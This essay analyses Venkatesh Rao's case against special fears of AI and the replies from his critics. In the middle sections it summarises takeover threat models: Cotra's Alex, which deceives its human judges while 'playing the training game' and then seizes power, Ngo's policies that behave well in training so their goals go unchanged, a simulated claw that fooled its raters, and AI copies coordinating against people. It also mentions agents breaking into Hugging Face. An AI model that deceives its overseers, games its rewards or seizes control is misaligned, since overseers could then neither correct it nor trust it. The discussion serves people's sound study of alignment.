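# Criticisms of Venkatesh Rao's Arguments Against AI Doom, and the Replies

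## Rao's argument that special fears of AI make no sense

Venkatesh Rao is a writer, independent researcher and consultant who is best known for his former blog, Ribbonfarm, according to the media site Flux. He has written online since 2007 and now publishes a weekly newsletter, Contraptions, which was called Ribbonfarm Studio between 2019 and 2024.

In 2022 Rao used the newsletter to attack an idea behind much AI safety research. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Many people who work on it fear that a highly capable system could pursue goals of its own and defeat any human attempt to correct it or switch it off. Rao thinks this fear is nonsense in an almost technical sense.

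Rao had held this view for years. In a June 2021 Twitter thread, *75. Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, he wrote that "There is no AI alignment problem" (Rao, 2021). He compared believers in artificial general intelligence to people who expect better and better airplanes to turn into a time machine, and he suspected clever people of overrating cleverness. He made the full argument in the essay "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism", which *Sitemap* lists among his newsletter's posts for 2022.

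### Pseudo-traits and the charge of nonsense

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao shares the usual worries about bridges collapsing and software failing, but he argues against fearing AI "in a special way", as a danger unlike that of any other technology. He traces such fear to hyperanthropomorphism, his word for crediting AI with "super" versions of certain human traits. These traits are sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. Rao calls them pseudo-traits because he thinks the terms are too ill-defined to reason with.

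Rao takes the charge of nonsense from Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Mind*. Ryle held that two expressions can share a grammar even though the ideas behind them follow different logical rules, and that treating those ideas alike leads to absurdity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* gives one of his examples. "The meaning of the word" has much the same form as "our village policeman", which refers to a man, so philosophers look for an object that the first phrase refers to, but there isn't one. Rao concludes that a sentence can be grammatical but meaningless, such as "water is triangular". On this view, people who use such sentences to plan for AI are like sailors who pack spells and spears because their map shows dragons, and who might find a spear useful against a shark, but only by luck.

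Rao thinks the pseudo-traits refer vaguely to something real, roughly as physicists use "dark matter" for something their equations can handle but they don't understand. He exempts careful philosophers, such as Ned Block on consciousness, who use the terms in narrower senses. He is criticizing the informal talk that he estimates makes up about 90 percent of popular discussion of AI.

### The bat and the salamander

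Rao replaces the pseudo-traits with an idea he trusts more. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, argued that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. A person can try to imagine flying at dusk and navigating by sonar, as a bat does, but this shows only what such a life would be like for a person. Nagel added, in passing, that he doubted the point had implications for an organism's behavior.

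Rao shortens "something it is like to be" to "SIILTBness". He says it is what the pseudo-trait words are collectively meant to describe, and that it comes with a coherent quality of experience. In his view, a word like "intelligence" therefore needs an entity with SIILTBness to refer to. Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many contributors worry about AI risk, dispute Rao's link between experience and danger in a thread also titled *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*.

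Rao assumes, without argument, that animals from about the salamander upwards have SIILTBness. For computers, he first grants his opponents the "Strong AI" view that computation can give rise to experience, though he doesn't believe it. He then offers a thought experiment called the Salamander of Theseus, after the ship whose owners replace it plank by plank.

Take a living salamander, S. Someone replaces its neurons one at a time with silicon circuits that do the same job, until the whole brain is silicon and S has become a robot, A. Someone also builds a second robot, B, with the same kind of silicon brain from scratch. The two robots behave alike. Rao sees four ways to describe what has happened:

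- The procedure slowly killed S and left two philosophical zombies, beings that act as if conscious and experience nothing.
- A has experience, and its twin B is a zombie.
- B has experience too, and S has come to know from the inside what it is like to be B.
- Experience emerged in A during the replacement, through its entanglement with a living brain, while B stayed a zombie. Rao calls this the Silicon Frankenstein option.

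None of these satisfies Rao or strikes him as obviously true. He sees no good reason why experience must appear or vanish along the way, and no good reason why it could not, so he stays open to the possibility of a computer having SIILTBness. He picked a salamander because salamanders aren't clever. He thinks experience has little or nothing to do with the level of intelligence, and that adding transistors to today's AI systems will not supply it.

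### Two conditions for a meaningful fear

Rao argues that a special fear of an AI system is coherent only if two conditions hold. There must be something it is like to be the system, and its experience must be an "enhanced entanglement with reality" compared with ours, along at least one of the pseudo-traits. Meeting both conditions would make the fear coherent, but not necessarily justified.

Rao complains that nearly everyone debates the second condition and skips the first. People notice that a person thinks two moves ahead, suppose that something else could think thirty moves ahead, and call that superintelligence. They cite AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Rao accepts that counting moves makes sense inside a closed game, but denies that anyone can infer a general quality of mind from it. By that measure, a printed bus schedule "thinks" a thousand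 moves ahead. He compares the inference to noticing that matter ranges from solid objects to clouds of vapor, deducing that ectoplasm exists, and then offering ectoplasm as evidence for ghosts.

Rao sees a similar problem with the word "intention." He accepts saying that someone who sets a thermostat to 68 degrees Fahrenheit has aligned a very simple machine's intention with their own. But he objects when people go on to use the same word for godlike machines with aims too complex for humans to grasp.

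He reconstructs in eight steps how sincere people come to fear AI, mostly, he thinks, without noticing what they are doing:

1. Words such as "intelligence" need SIILTBness to anchor them.
2. People who fear AI pass over this and go straight to the words.
3. They extrapolate the traits from things they can count, such as moves ahead or the size of a model.
4. They turn the extrapolated number back into a trait, so that twice the moves ahead becomes twice the intelligence.
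5. They infer that other traits, sentience for instance, are rising in parallel.
6. They quietly give the composite an inner life after all, and name it "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "superintelligence".
7. They argue about how this imagined being would behave, on the basis of its super-traits.
8. They conclude that its behavior is a unique class of threat, one that calls for "alignment" in some sense different in kind from aligning the wheels of a car.

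### Why a body matters and internet data does not suffice

Rao then tries to supply the missing first condition himself, using robots. A robot has situatedness, meaning that it has a particular place in space and time and a boundary against the rest of the world. It can also have embodiment, meaning that it is made of matter that it treats as its own and tries to protect or maintain. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset connected to the robot's sensors and motors could occupy its place, and their brain could register damage to its body as pain. Rao takes this as a sign that there could be something it is like to be the robot, at least in a rudimentary form.

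The two properties matter because they make possible what Rao calls worldlike experience, which is input structured enough for a learner to separate itself from a world outside it. He treats this as equivalent to SIILTBness, so an entity's experience is worldlike exactly to the extent that there is something it is like to be that entity. His model is the human infant, whose mind William James described as a "blooming, buzzing confusion". From this, a small child somehow forms an "I" with a physical boundary, becomes convinced that a world exists beyond it, sorts perceptions between the two, builds mental maps of both, and recognizes that some things in that world also have minds.

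Rao argues that the sorting succeeds because there really is a world and it really does divide that way. The child can see and feel that objects within reach have three full dimensions. Farther away, the view shifts predictably as the child moves. Mountains and clouds keep only a trace of depth, and the night sky has none. A learner can use this structure to build an efficient model of space and to work out where its own body ends.

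GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, the OpenAI text and image models that Rao had in view, learned from material scraped off the internet. He calls that material a "junk-heap" of recorded sensations, mixed with text by people whom the model hasn't yet modeled. A baby's visual field is about the world. The heap, he holds, is not about anything, so a system that learns from it has no way to begin separating itself from a world. It follows for him that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3, and that a superintelligent GPT makes as much sense as Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the color blue. (Rao revised part of this view of language models in February 2023, in the essay "Text is All You Need".)

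Rao leaves two gaps in his argument. A model might have a surreal, dream-like experience, with some sense of time from the order of its training data but no space, body or physics. Such a system could conceivably be dangerous in the way a psychotic person with a brick is, though Rao classes that danger as "sub" rather than "super". He also does not insist on a robot body. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, whose games against itself gave it an experience of time and a very impoverished world to sort.

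### Ghosts, sharks and ordinary accidents

Rao sees one remaining path to a real alignment problem. Developers would have to feed an AI vast amounts of structured sensory data until a self emerged, raise its abilities far above the human level, and wait for it to turn hostile or indifferent to people. He considers this about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

The essay gives little argument for odds that long, but Rao offered more in the comments beneath it on Contraptions, after a reader asked what would happen if researchers did train capable robots in this way. He replied that any AI with full SIILTBness would automatically have other properties that make aligning it a normal engineering problem, closer to "aligning" with "sharks or Sars-cov-2 at best." He also argued that a machine with a hundred times more computing power than a human would not be a hundred times better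 at getting things done in the world, because the difficulty lies in dealing with reality. He suspects that the returns to computing power level off and that humans are already close to the plateau, which might partly explain why evolution has produced nothing smarter.

Rao counts many dangers as normal engineering risks, meaning that established methods of risk management can handle them. They include drones that kill more efficiently than missiles, AI that misreads X-rays, a faulty software update that disables whole fleets of Teslas and causes pile-ups, trading algorithms that lose billions, and the harms of social media feeds. The category has no upper limit on damage, since his examples of ordinary technological fear include nuclear weapons that could end the world. In the comments on Contraptions, another reader described an AI that copies itself and encrypts the hard disks of most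 computers. Rao classed that as normal too, as an extension of learning to deal with reactor meltdowns and toxic leaks.

### Superhistory, the alternative

Rao had already suggested in "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence" that AI is better understood as "Artificial Time", a store of experience that a person can attach to their own mind. Rao (2021), in *Superhistory Redux*, dates that piece to May 11, 2021. The idea is based on the fact that training a model requires an enormous amount of data and very powerful computers, but the finished model often runs on a cheap device. Someone with a phone can therefore use centuries' worth of accumulated experience.

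His main example is Magnus Carlsen, who grew up practicing against chess programs and in 2013 defeated Viswanathan Anand, a player 21 years his senior. Rao reckons that Carlsen was more like 200 years old in terms of the chess experience he had absorbed. A 46-year-old essayist with a good AI writing assistant might likewise write like a 1,046-year-old. Rao admits that he made the numbers up. Some of the stored time is not human, since AlphaGo Zero generated its own experience and self-driving cars pool theirs. But in this model a person still does the acting, with more experience to draw on than one lifetime allows. In the later essay, Rao says that the model raises no unusual fears. He concedes that it may also be philosophical nonsense, though of a different kind, because people understand time so poorly.

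### The argument as premises

The seventh premise below comes from Rao's comments, and the others come from "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism".

1. Special fears of AI depend on crediting machines with "super" versions of pseudo-traits such as intelligence and intention.
2. Pseudo-traits have a definite meaning only when they describe an entity that there is something it is like to be.
3. A special fear of an AI system is therefore meaningful only if there is something it is like to be that system and its experience is enhanced relative to ours.
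4. There is something it is like to be a system only if it has worldlike experience, and the most promising way to give it that is to make it situated and embodied.
5. Data from the internet is not about a world, so models that learn from it have at best a dream-like experience.
6. Progress on countable measures, such as moves ahead or model size, does not show that a general superintelligence is possible or even a coherent idea.
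7. An AI that did have worldlike experience would still be a normal engineering risk, because more computing power does not bring a proportional gain in the ability to act in the world.
8. Established methods of risk management can address the dangers that remain.

Rao concludes that there is no reason for any special fear of AI, and that an alignment problem distinct from ordinary engineering is about as likely to become real as ghosts are.

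## The objection that he attacks a position nobody holds

Many of Rao's critics think he has written about the wrong subject. He argues that a special fear of an AI system is meaningless unless there is something it is like to be that system, which makes conscious experience a precondition of danger. The people he criticizes mostly worry about what a system can do and what its training has led it to pursue. A program that can outwit the people trying to switch it off is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

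Rao has a partial answer to this objection. He argues that his opponents leave conscious experience out at first, then bring it back without noticing when they imagine a single being called "AGI" and reason about how it would behave. Quoting researchers who disclaim any interest in consciousness therefore doesn't refute him. A better test is whether an argument for danger still works without assuming experience at any step.

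### The first complaints

One reader on LessWrong stopped reading the essay early because it seemed to be about consciousness, which the reader thought had very little to do with AI fears as people there usually describe them. The reader skipped to the end to see if Rao connected the two, then asked whom he was arguing against. Another participant guessed, with low confidence, that Rao considers experience necessary for acting effectively in the world.

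That guess is probably the best way to make the essay consistent. Rao comes close to stating it himself when he denies that training on internet data could fuel "super" agent-like behavior. But it turns his point about language, that fear of this system is meaningless, into a prediction that the system will never be able to do much, and evidence can count against that prediction.

A commenter on Rao's essay was angrier, and suspected that Rao had never spoken to an alignment researcher. The commenter said that such researchers face a specific technical challenge, which they could explain in any amount of detail without using the word "intelligence". According to the commenter, they use the word to mean the ability to plan, act as an agent and model the world.

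Two readers took up the offer. One asked for a paper or a book, as long as its author had not swapped "intelligence" for "an even bigger undefined abstraction". The other asked for reading suggestions. The critic gave them nothing, and nobody else in the thread replied to them. This is awkward for the critic, especially since "agency" is hardly clearer than "intelligence", but it doesn't show that no such text exists.

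### The fullest reply

The closest thing to an answer came from ukc10014, a pseudonymous LessWrong user who linked in the same comments to an essay titled "Responding to 'Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism'", the user's first post on the site. ukc10014 thought Rao's wide following in the technology world made a detailed response worthwhile, and was willing to offer a version to a magazine such as *Noema*, where policymakers might see it.

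The essay's author doubts that anyone needs the idea of SIILTBness to discuss the risks of AI, though it might matter to whether AGI is feasible. The author suspects that Rao's question is a more confusing version of an older one, whether AI systems understand anything, which could be tested by watching what they do. GPT-3 could give fairly sensible answers to a prompt about a worker who had died. Suppose a later model could also go online with its owner's credit card. Its actions would show whether it knew that people in Britain or America often send flowers to the family, whether it could find the address and place the order, and whether it would stop at flowers or commission a mausoleum modeled on the one at Halicarnassus.

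ukc10014 leaves open whether long and intricate planning requires experience. Rao might also be right that an AI without physical grounding would run into insurmountable difficulties. Even so, it could break things while trying, and people would have an economic incentive to fix the obvious failures without finding a hidden and more serious one.

The essay then cites two texts from 2022, one by Ajeya Cotra and one by Richard Ngo, as examples of what alignment researchers actually argue. Its author finds that neither text appeals to sentience, consciousness or experience, and that neither describes a superintelligence made by simply increasing a pseudo-trait. The original texts support the first claim, but the second is less certain.

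### Cotra's scenario

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex sees a computer screen and produces keystrokes. Magma trains it to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning, in which Alex tries things and receives rewards for doing well, many of them from human judges. Cotra calls the method "human feedback on diverse tasks".

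She makes three assumptions. Companies race to build the most powerful models they can. The method keeps working as models grow, until they can advance science on their own and could defeat humanity if they were so inclined. Companies also take only basic precautions against a takeover. She isn't predicting that companies will be this reckless, and adopts those assumptions to see what would happen without special safety efforts. If all three hold, she thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not. It happens in five steps:

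1. Magma trains Alex to be competent at a wide range of tasks and to behave well as far as human judges can tell.
2. Alex becomes a creative planner that can handle unfamiliar problems.
3. Alex develops situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is in. It understands how Magma trains it and how its judges think.
4. Alex "plays the training game", which means that it tries to look safe while deceiving its judges wherever deception earns more reward.
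5. Magma sets many copies of Alex to work in the outside world, and human control weakens. Seizing power then becomes the best way for Alex to secure its rewards, or to achieve most other goals it might have.

The first two steps describe a training method and an ability. Rao could object to the second, since he thinks data from the internet isn't about a world. Cotra expects training to overcome this, because a model can predict one kind of text fairly well from crude statistics, but to predict many kinds very accurately it has to pick up deeper principles, such as how physical objects behave and how people think. This disagreement is about what training produces, so asking what it is like to be Alex won't settle it.

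Alex also differs from the systems Rao had in mind because it acts, observes the result and acts again. AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way, and Rao allows that it may have experience, so it's hard to see how he could rule out experience in Alex.

The third step comes closest to his concerns. Cotra counts the ability to make predictions about oneself "as distinct from the rest of the world" as part of situational awareness, which sounds much like Rao's infant forming an "I". She places minds and machines along a spectrum, starting with video-game characters that give no sign of knowing about anything outside the game. GPT-3 can state that OpenAI trained it, but it can't consistently predict a description of its own architecture. Mice are further along, followed by dogs that steal food when nobody is looking, then schoolchildren. Alex would resemble a student who knows how a professor's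 politics affect the grading. Many of these examples have experiences, but their place on the spectrum depends on how much they can work out about their situation and use.

This creates a dilemma for Rao. If a system can model itself and its trainers without experience, then experience isn't a precondition of this danger. If such modeling brings experience with it, as his account of the infant suggests, then a situationally aware system meets his first condition. He can avoid both conclusions by predicting that systems like Alex won't develop the ability, and later tests of AI models provide evidence about that prediction.

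The fourth step uses many mental terms, such as "knowingly" and "deliberately", but the deception it describes doesn't require Alex to feel tempted. When Cotra says that training "incentivizes" deception, she means only that Alex would get more reward for it than for other behavior. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding this than for saying it. Better judges would help, but even if they punished every lie they caught, Alex would still be rewarded for the ones they missed.

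Rao has more reason to be suspicious of the fifth step. For the case where Alex isn't pursuing reward, Cotra compares its copies to an alien species that lives under human control and would be better off free. She says that an Alex willing to leave humans fully in charge would be like someone with Stockholm syndrome. Such language can lead readers to assume that an AI has an inner life, but the argument doesn't need that assumption. If a program chooses plans by their expected results, and human interference would spoil those results, it will tend to choose plans that prevent the interference, whether or not it minds being controlled.

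### Ngo's three phases

Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, gives a similar account in machine learning terms. He writes about "policies", the rules by which trained networks choose their actions.

In Ngo's first phase, policies learn to plan toward goals. A policy's goals are the outcomes that it "robustly represents as having high value". A policy without goals can still follow heuristics, which link situations to actions without considering outcomes. As evidence that networks can represent outcomes, Ngo cites a system trained on a version of Capture the Flag. Researchers found a neuron in the system that activates when the other side takes its flag. He thinks most policies of the time relied mainly on heuristics, but he expects more capable ones to plan.

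Some of the goals will be bad because rewards are imperfect. In an experiment Ngo cites, researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball by rewarding it according to human judgments of its performance. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding it. Ngo calls such cases toy examples with few real-world effects, but they do show a system learning to mislead people, whether or not it intended to.

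Rao also objects to the word "intention", which he accepts for a thermostat but not for a godlike machine. Ngo's definition of a goal covers some of the cases in between. Ngo admits it isn't very precise, but researchers can look inside a network for representations of outcomes without needing to know whether the network has a point of view.

The second phase adds situational awareness, a term that Ngo takes from Cotra. He notes in a footnote that it may sound like self-awareness, the reading Rao would expect, but that he doesn't intend connotations such as introspection or consciousness. A policy with situational awareness might behave well during training because doing so leads people to deploy it or prevents training from changing its goals. Ngo argues that finding a clever way to solve a task takes the same reasoning skills as finding a clever way to convince people that it's solved.

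In the third phase, policies become too capable for people to supervise, and they pursue their goals with more resources and over longer periods. Ngo relies here on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, that survival and resources are useful for almost any final goal. He concedes that there is little direct evidence about AGI, and this phase involves a lot of speculation about how goals generalize, but it doesn't involve experience.

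Still, Ngo's text wouldn't have satisfied the two readers who wanted an account without the word "intelligence", because he uses it freely. He defines AGI as an artificial agent whose general abilities, such as planning and memory, let it match or beat people at many kinds of mental work, but says this isn't precise. He argues that important concepts often start off vague, as "energy" did in 17th-century physics. Rao makes a similar allowance when he compares the pseudo-traits to dark matter. He and Ngo disagree about whether anyone can reason usefully with such a term while it is still vague.

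An editor could cut the word from at least the third phase, where Ngo lists what the systems would be able to do, including working too fast for people to monitor, inventing new sciences and making up acceptable-sounding reasons for bad actions.

Ngo's earlier passage on brain size is harder to fix. He notes that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people can vastly outthink chimpanzees. Neural networks regularly triple in size, so he expects systems that can vastly outthink people soon after the first human-level ones. This looks a lot like what Rao calls extrapolating a trait from something countable, and ukc10014 was too quick to say that nobody does it. Ngo has other reasons for his expectation, such as better algorithms and the biological limits on brains. But Ngo's third phase needs extremely capable systems, so Rao has found a real weakness that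 has nothing to do with consciousness.

### A search with nobody behind it

A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, used evolution to argue that something without a mind can be dangerous. By most definitions evolution isn't sentient, intelligent or an agent, but it produces viruses that kill people and disrupt societies. A virus needs hosts to copy itself, so it probably won't kill everybody. The commenter argued that if virus evolution lacked that limit and ran a thousand times faster, everyone would be dead within months.

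The commenter then imagined a computer that searches for industrial robot designs by brute force. It simulates each design's effects on the world and picks the design whose effects come closest to a target. With 10^100000 calculations, it would find designs that were extraordinarily good at hitting the target and also good at persuading people to build them. Humanity would lose some control of its future as soon as someone looked at the results.

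This is a good counterexample to Rao's first condition, since there's no reason to think it is like anything to be the search. It doesn't work well as a forecast, because nobody will ever have that much computing power. The commenter accepted that a real system would need intelligence to narrow the search, and defined intelligence by how many bits of evidence a search requires. This definition is more exact than the talk Rao complains about, but it's easiest to apply when someone has already specified the options and the target. The commenter also said that the most pessimistic researchers make this version of the argument, and that other versions do rest on something like agency or intelligence.

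Another problem with the example is that it assumes the computer already has a perfect simulation of the world, while Rao thinks coping with reality is the difficult part. But Rao himself had compared embodied AI to a virus, and he admitted in the same comment that people aren't doing great against viruses.

### Whom Rao was addressing

Rao can reply that he wasn't talking about Cotra or Ngo, since his stated target is the informal talk that makes up "about 90%" of popular discourse on AI. In the comments he added that he had written the essay to mark the limits of his interest. He thought a debate with people who fear AI would be about as meaningful as one between creationists and evolutionists, and he was content for both sides to carry on and see who turned out to be right.

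Rao also complained that LessWrong readers reduced his position to one line. He had some reason to, because the thread's most upvoted comment came from someone who admitted to skimming the essay. The person who shared the essay on the EA Forum quoted that admission and said the LessWrong replies weren't really engaging with him.

A few readers partly supported him. ukc10014 allowed that his complaint about language may be a fair criticism of mass-media writing about AI, but thought most alignment researchers are careful with these words. A commenter under Rao's essay largely agreed with his conclusions and compared imagined superintelligences to the creature in the film *Alien*, because both pursue their goals relentlessly and without empathy. The commenter saw them as a few human traits magnified and cut off from the rest, but added that such monsters could still be real dangers.

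The EA Forum commenter who proposed the robot search also credited Rao with "an actually valid objection", that the text and image generators of the time might not be very dangerous. But the commenter rejected the core of Rao's argument.

Some people do hold the view Rao attacks. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot was sentient, and ukc10014 reports some embarrassment about this among people who work on alignment. Popular talk about AI also conflates consciousness, intelligence and danger.

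Rao can't limit his evidence to popular talk and then dismiss alignment itself. He calls alignment a made-up problem, and he makes no exception for technical research when he gives odds against its ever becoming a coherent one. He also promises to interpret the fear of AI as generously as he can, which should have led him to the best arguments available, but his eight-step reconstruction cites no author. He adds that people go through the steps unconsciously, which makes it hard for a reader to check whether anyone does. He may not have seen Cotra's and Ngo's texts, which appeared in the same year as his essay. But Bostrom had published the argument about instrumental convergence in 2012, and it requires a system that plans toward a goal, whether or not that system has subjective experience.

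## The objection that metaphors stand in for technical claims

If Rao's opponents are making concrete predictions about AI systems, he needs concrete answers, but he often offers comparisons instead. One commenter on his essay complained that his objections "mostly dance around the empirical claims about AI systems". ukc10014 found Rao's points about alignment hard to engage with because Rao had buried them in such a wide-ranging discussion.

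Arguing by comparison is legitimate. Someone can show that an inference is invalid by applying it to another case and getting an absurd result, and Rao is good at this. But no comparison can establish how capable a machine will become, and Rao sometimes writes as if his comparisons had established this.

### Dragons, a bus schedule and alchemy

Rao compares fear of AI to fear of the dragons on an old map, and asks where anyone would start if told "we must study and classify dragons!" The question is fair, because a warning about "superintelligence" that doesn't describe how the danger would arise gives people nothing to work on.

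The comparison only works as a dismissal, though, if we already know there are no dragons. Alignment researchers can also start from small examples of systems misleading their judges, such as the simulated claw that learned to look as if it were holding a ball, and study which rewards produce that behavior. Rao thinks preparations for imaginary dangers can only help by accident, but if researchers design a safeguard after watching systems mislead people, its success wouldn't be accidental.

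Rao's bus schedule example is a better argument. He says the schedule "thinks" 1,000 moves ahead and is "smarter" than anyone who can't memorize it, and that he isn't trying to be cute. The example refutes the idea that whatever looks further ahead must be more intelligent, and it should make people wary of treating a model's size as a measure of its intelligence.

A commenter on LessWrong replied by imagining roadworks that force the buses to take a diversion. The schedule would be badly wrong and would stay wrong, because the people who wrote it did all the planning before they printed it. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, works out a new plan after every move its opponent makes.

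Rao has shown that counting moves is a bad measure, but there could be better ones, such as how reliably a system gets a result when circumstances change. A bus schedule would do very badly on that test, and AI systems could do better or worse on it without anyone settling what "intelligence" means.

Rao would point out that Go is a closed world with no gap between map and territory, so success at Go doesn't prove that a machine could succeed at politics or war. But another LessWrong commenter asked why a machine that beats every human at chess couldn't beat them at politics or war too, and it isn't enough to answer that the world is more complicated than a board. Someone else in the thread asked where machine ability would stop, and whether one program could play superhuman chess, drive a million miles without an accident and create a billion-dollar company. The commenter noted that a skeptic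 could at least make a clear prediction by naming an amount of computing power below which no AI could do all of this, but Rao's essay contains no such prediction.

Rao (2021) made the alchemy comparison earlier, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, where he called AGI "a bit like the philosopher's stone of AI". He credited the idea with inspiring talented people to build interesting systems at OpenAI and DeepMind, much as alchemy had led to chemistry. But chemists eventually stopped needing dreams of gold or an elixir of life to think about reactions, and Rao was waiting for AI to go through the same change. He offered "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence" as his own attempt at an equivalent of chemistry for AI.

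Rao's comparison with alchemy is a useful reminder that people can do good work for bad reasons. Building GPT-3 didn't prove that its engineers were right about AGI. But the comparison is awkward for Rao because the alchemists' goal turned out to be possible. In the 20th century, physicists turned one element into another through nuclear reactions, which the alchemists had no way to produce.

Rao therefore needs a separate reason to think that AGI is incoherent, and he gives one in the thread. A universal computer is general in the precise sense that it can carry out any computation, but it doesn't follow that intelligence can be general in the same way. He adds that he doesn't think humans are general intelligences either, which weakens his case as a response to fear of AI. Humans came to dominate the planet without being general intelligences in his sense, so presumably a machine wouldn't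 need to be one to be dangerous.

Rao has since described this problem with metaphors himself. In August 2026, in the AI-assisted section of his newsletter, he discussed OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He warned that a metaphor can begin by capturing something real and "end by silently supplying evidence for itself". He was criticizing people who described the agents as a civilization, but the warning also applies to the ghosts in his 2022 essay. Ghosts first appear there as an example of a fear that makes no sense. By the end, he uses them to state the probability of a real alignment problem, without having measured anything.

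### Byrnes's question

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about brain-like AI, tried to get Rao to commit to a position. Byrnes said the essay had the basic structure of a bad argument, though he admitted at the end that he had only skimmed it. In that argument, someone claims that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, won't lead to AGI, concludes that worrying about AGI is silly, and then describes another line of research that will definitely lead to it.

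In Rao's case, the other line of research is training an AI in a robot body. Byrnes supposed for the sake of argument that powerful AI requires this. People can train AI systems this way, and he was completely confident that somebody eventually would if there were no other way to build AGI. He thought the body would not limit the system much either, since it could presumably copy its mind into a similar virtual body and would then need only computing power.

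Byrnes asked which of these Rao believed, allowing that it might be more than one, or something else:

- Nobody will ever make AI that way.
- This kind of AI definitely won't want to crush humanity.
- This kind of AI definitely couldn't crush humanity even if it wanted to.

Byrnes disagreed with all three. He argued that "never" is a very long time and that nobody has solved the alignment problem. He also expected that people would eventually be able to run the algorithms of the mathematician John von Neumann's brain 100 times faster and in billions of copies.

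Another LessWrong user posted the question for Byrnes because only paying subscribers could comment on Rao's essay. It's a good question because Rao can't dismiss it as nonsense. He had himself proposed embodied training as the way to build a system that there is something it is like to be, so he has to say what such a system would do.

Rao thought the path to such a system was full of "massively unlikely developments", but he conceded that forever is a long time. He replied that the system would be a normal engineering risk, like sharks or Sars-CoV-2. Sharks and viruses don't plan against the people trying to control them, and in that reply Rao didn't directly say whether the system would want to harm anyone, or which of its properties would make it manageable.

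His answer was mostly that the returns to computing power level off and that humans are already near the plateau. "Computation is a powerful force, but reality is more powerful," he wrote. The user who posted the question took him to be choosing the third option.

### Where humans sit on the curve

This is the closest Rao comes to a technical claim, and simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the part about humans. The following curve is an illustration, not Rao's own:

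A = c / (c + k)

Here c is computing power, with a human at c = 1, and A is the ability to get things done in the world, as a share of the maximum possible. The constant k is the amount of computing power that gives half the maximum. Ability always rises with computing power but never quite reaches 1, so the curve is nonlinear and levels off, as Rao says it should. Suppose a machine has 100 times the computing power of a human:

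| Human ability (c = 1) | Value of k | Machine ability (c = 100) | Machine compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.999 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.92 | 9.2 times |

Rao is right in every row that 100 times the computing power doesn't bring 100 times the ability. But the machine is only slightly more capable than a person if humans are at 0.9, and nearly twice as capable if they are at 0.5. The reassuring conclusion depends on the human level, which Rao asserts without measuring.

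He does offer some indirect evidence, such as evolution's failure to produce anything smarter than humans. But larger brains require more food and make births more dangerous, and companies that build data centers don't face those constraints. In the 2021 thread he mentioned the "sad or unimpressive life stories" of people with record IQs, and warned that anyone who became twice as smart might be disappointed by the results. He may well be right, but people with record IQs still have human brains and lifespans. They are all near c = 1, so their lives are weak evidence about c = 100.

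Even the top row is less comforting than it looks, because a small advantage at each step of a plan can become a large advantage overall. Suppose A is the chance of getting one step right, and the plan has 20 independent steps that must all succeed. Someone who gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the plan about 12 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is about 98 percent. Real plans usually leave room for second attempts, which would narrow the gap.

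Rao might reject the whole exercise. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, criticizes the effective altruism movement and the AI safety groups around it for being good at stating uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. That criticism is reasonable here, because nobody knows whether "ability to act in the world" is a single quantity, and putting it at 0.9 makes it sound better understood than it is. But Rao's main answer to Byrnes, that this ability levels off and humans are near the limit, also fails if there is no such quantity.

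The claim also fits badly with what Rao wrote in 2021. In "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence", he said that an AI can log experience at "decades per week", without the survival pressures that make people cautious about exploring. He imagined turning hiring into a game that an AI could practice against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. The AI would then pick surprising candidates who performed in "almost magically effective ways". Hiring involves dealing with people and organizations, which is the sort of reality he later said computing power couldn't overcome. If a machine could improve on human judgment by that much, humans can't have been near the limit.

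### Copies

Even if each agent's ability levels off, there can still be many agents. The user who had posted Byrnes's question told Rao that he was underestimating speed, single-mindedness and the ability to coordinate with perfect replicas. According to this critic, an ordinary person can't take over the US government mainly because they would have to coordinate with many other people without getting arrested, not because they lack intelligence. An AI could avoid this problem by copying itself.

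On the toy curve, each of a million copies at 0.9 is no better than one human at 0.9. Together they could do far more, especially if they worked faster than people and shared a goal.

Rao thought that phrases like "instant self-replication" were doing "way too much work". He accused his opponents of imagining supercomputers that spread through the universe like bacteria in a petri dish. He has a point, because copies need chips and electricity that somebody owns. Perfect cooperation among the copies is also an assumption, and the others might repeat any mistake that one of them made.

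But the danger doesn't require an AI that spreads by itself. ukc10014 pointed out that people would deploy the copies, for profit, prestige or an advantage over rival countries. If the copies started working together against human interests, people, who are bad at coordinating, might find it hard to respond. Rao had answered the more speculative version of the objection but not this one.

### Are these normal engineering risks?

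Rao can accept that copies would be dangerous and still say that engineers know how to deal with dangerous things. He calls everything from bridges to trading algorithms hard but "not categorically novel".

ukc10014 objected that these examples are too different to teach one lesson. Bridges are an old technology and mostly fail one at a time. Thermostats and steering systems are simple, and manufacturers handle their faults through recalls and lawsuits. A bad software update could hurt people in many countries at once. Nuclear weapons and armed drones do their damage because some people aim them at others. What most of the examples share is that experts understand them fairly well and the damage stays in one area. None involves software that is actively trying to deceive or defeat its users.

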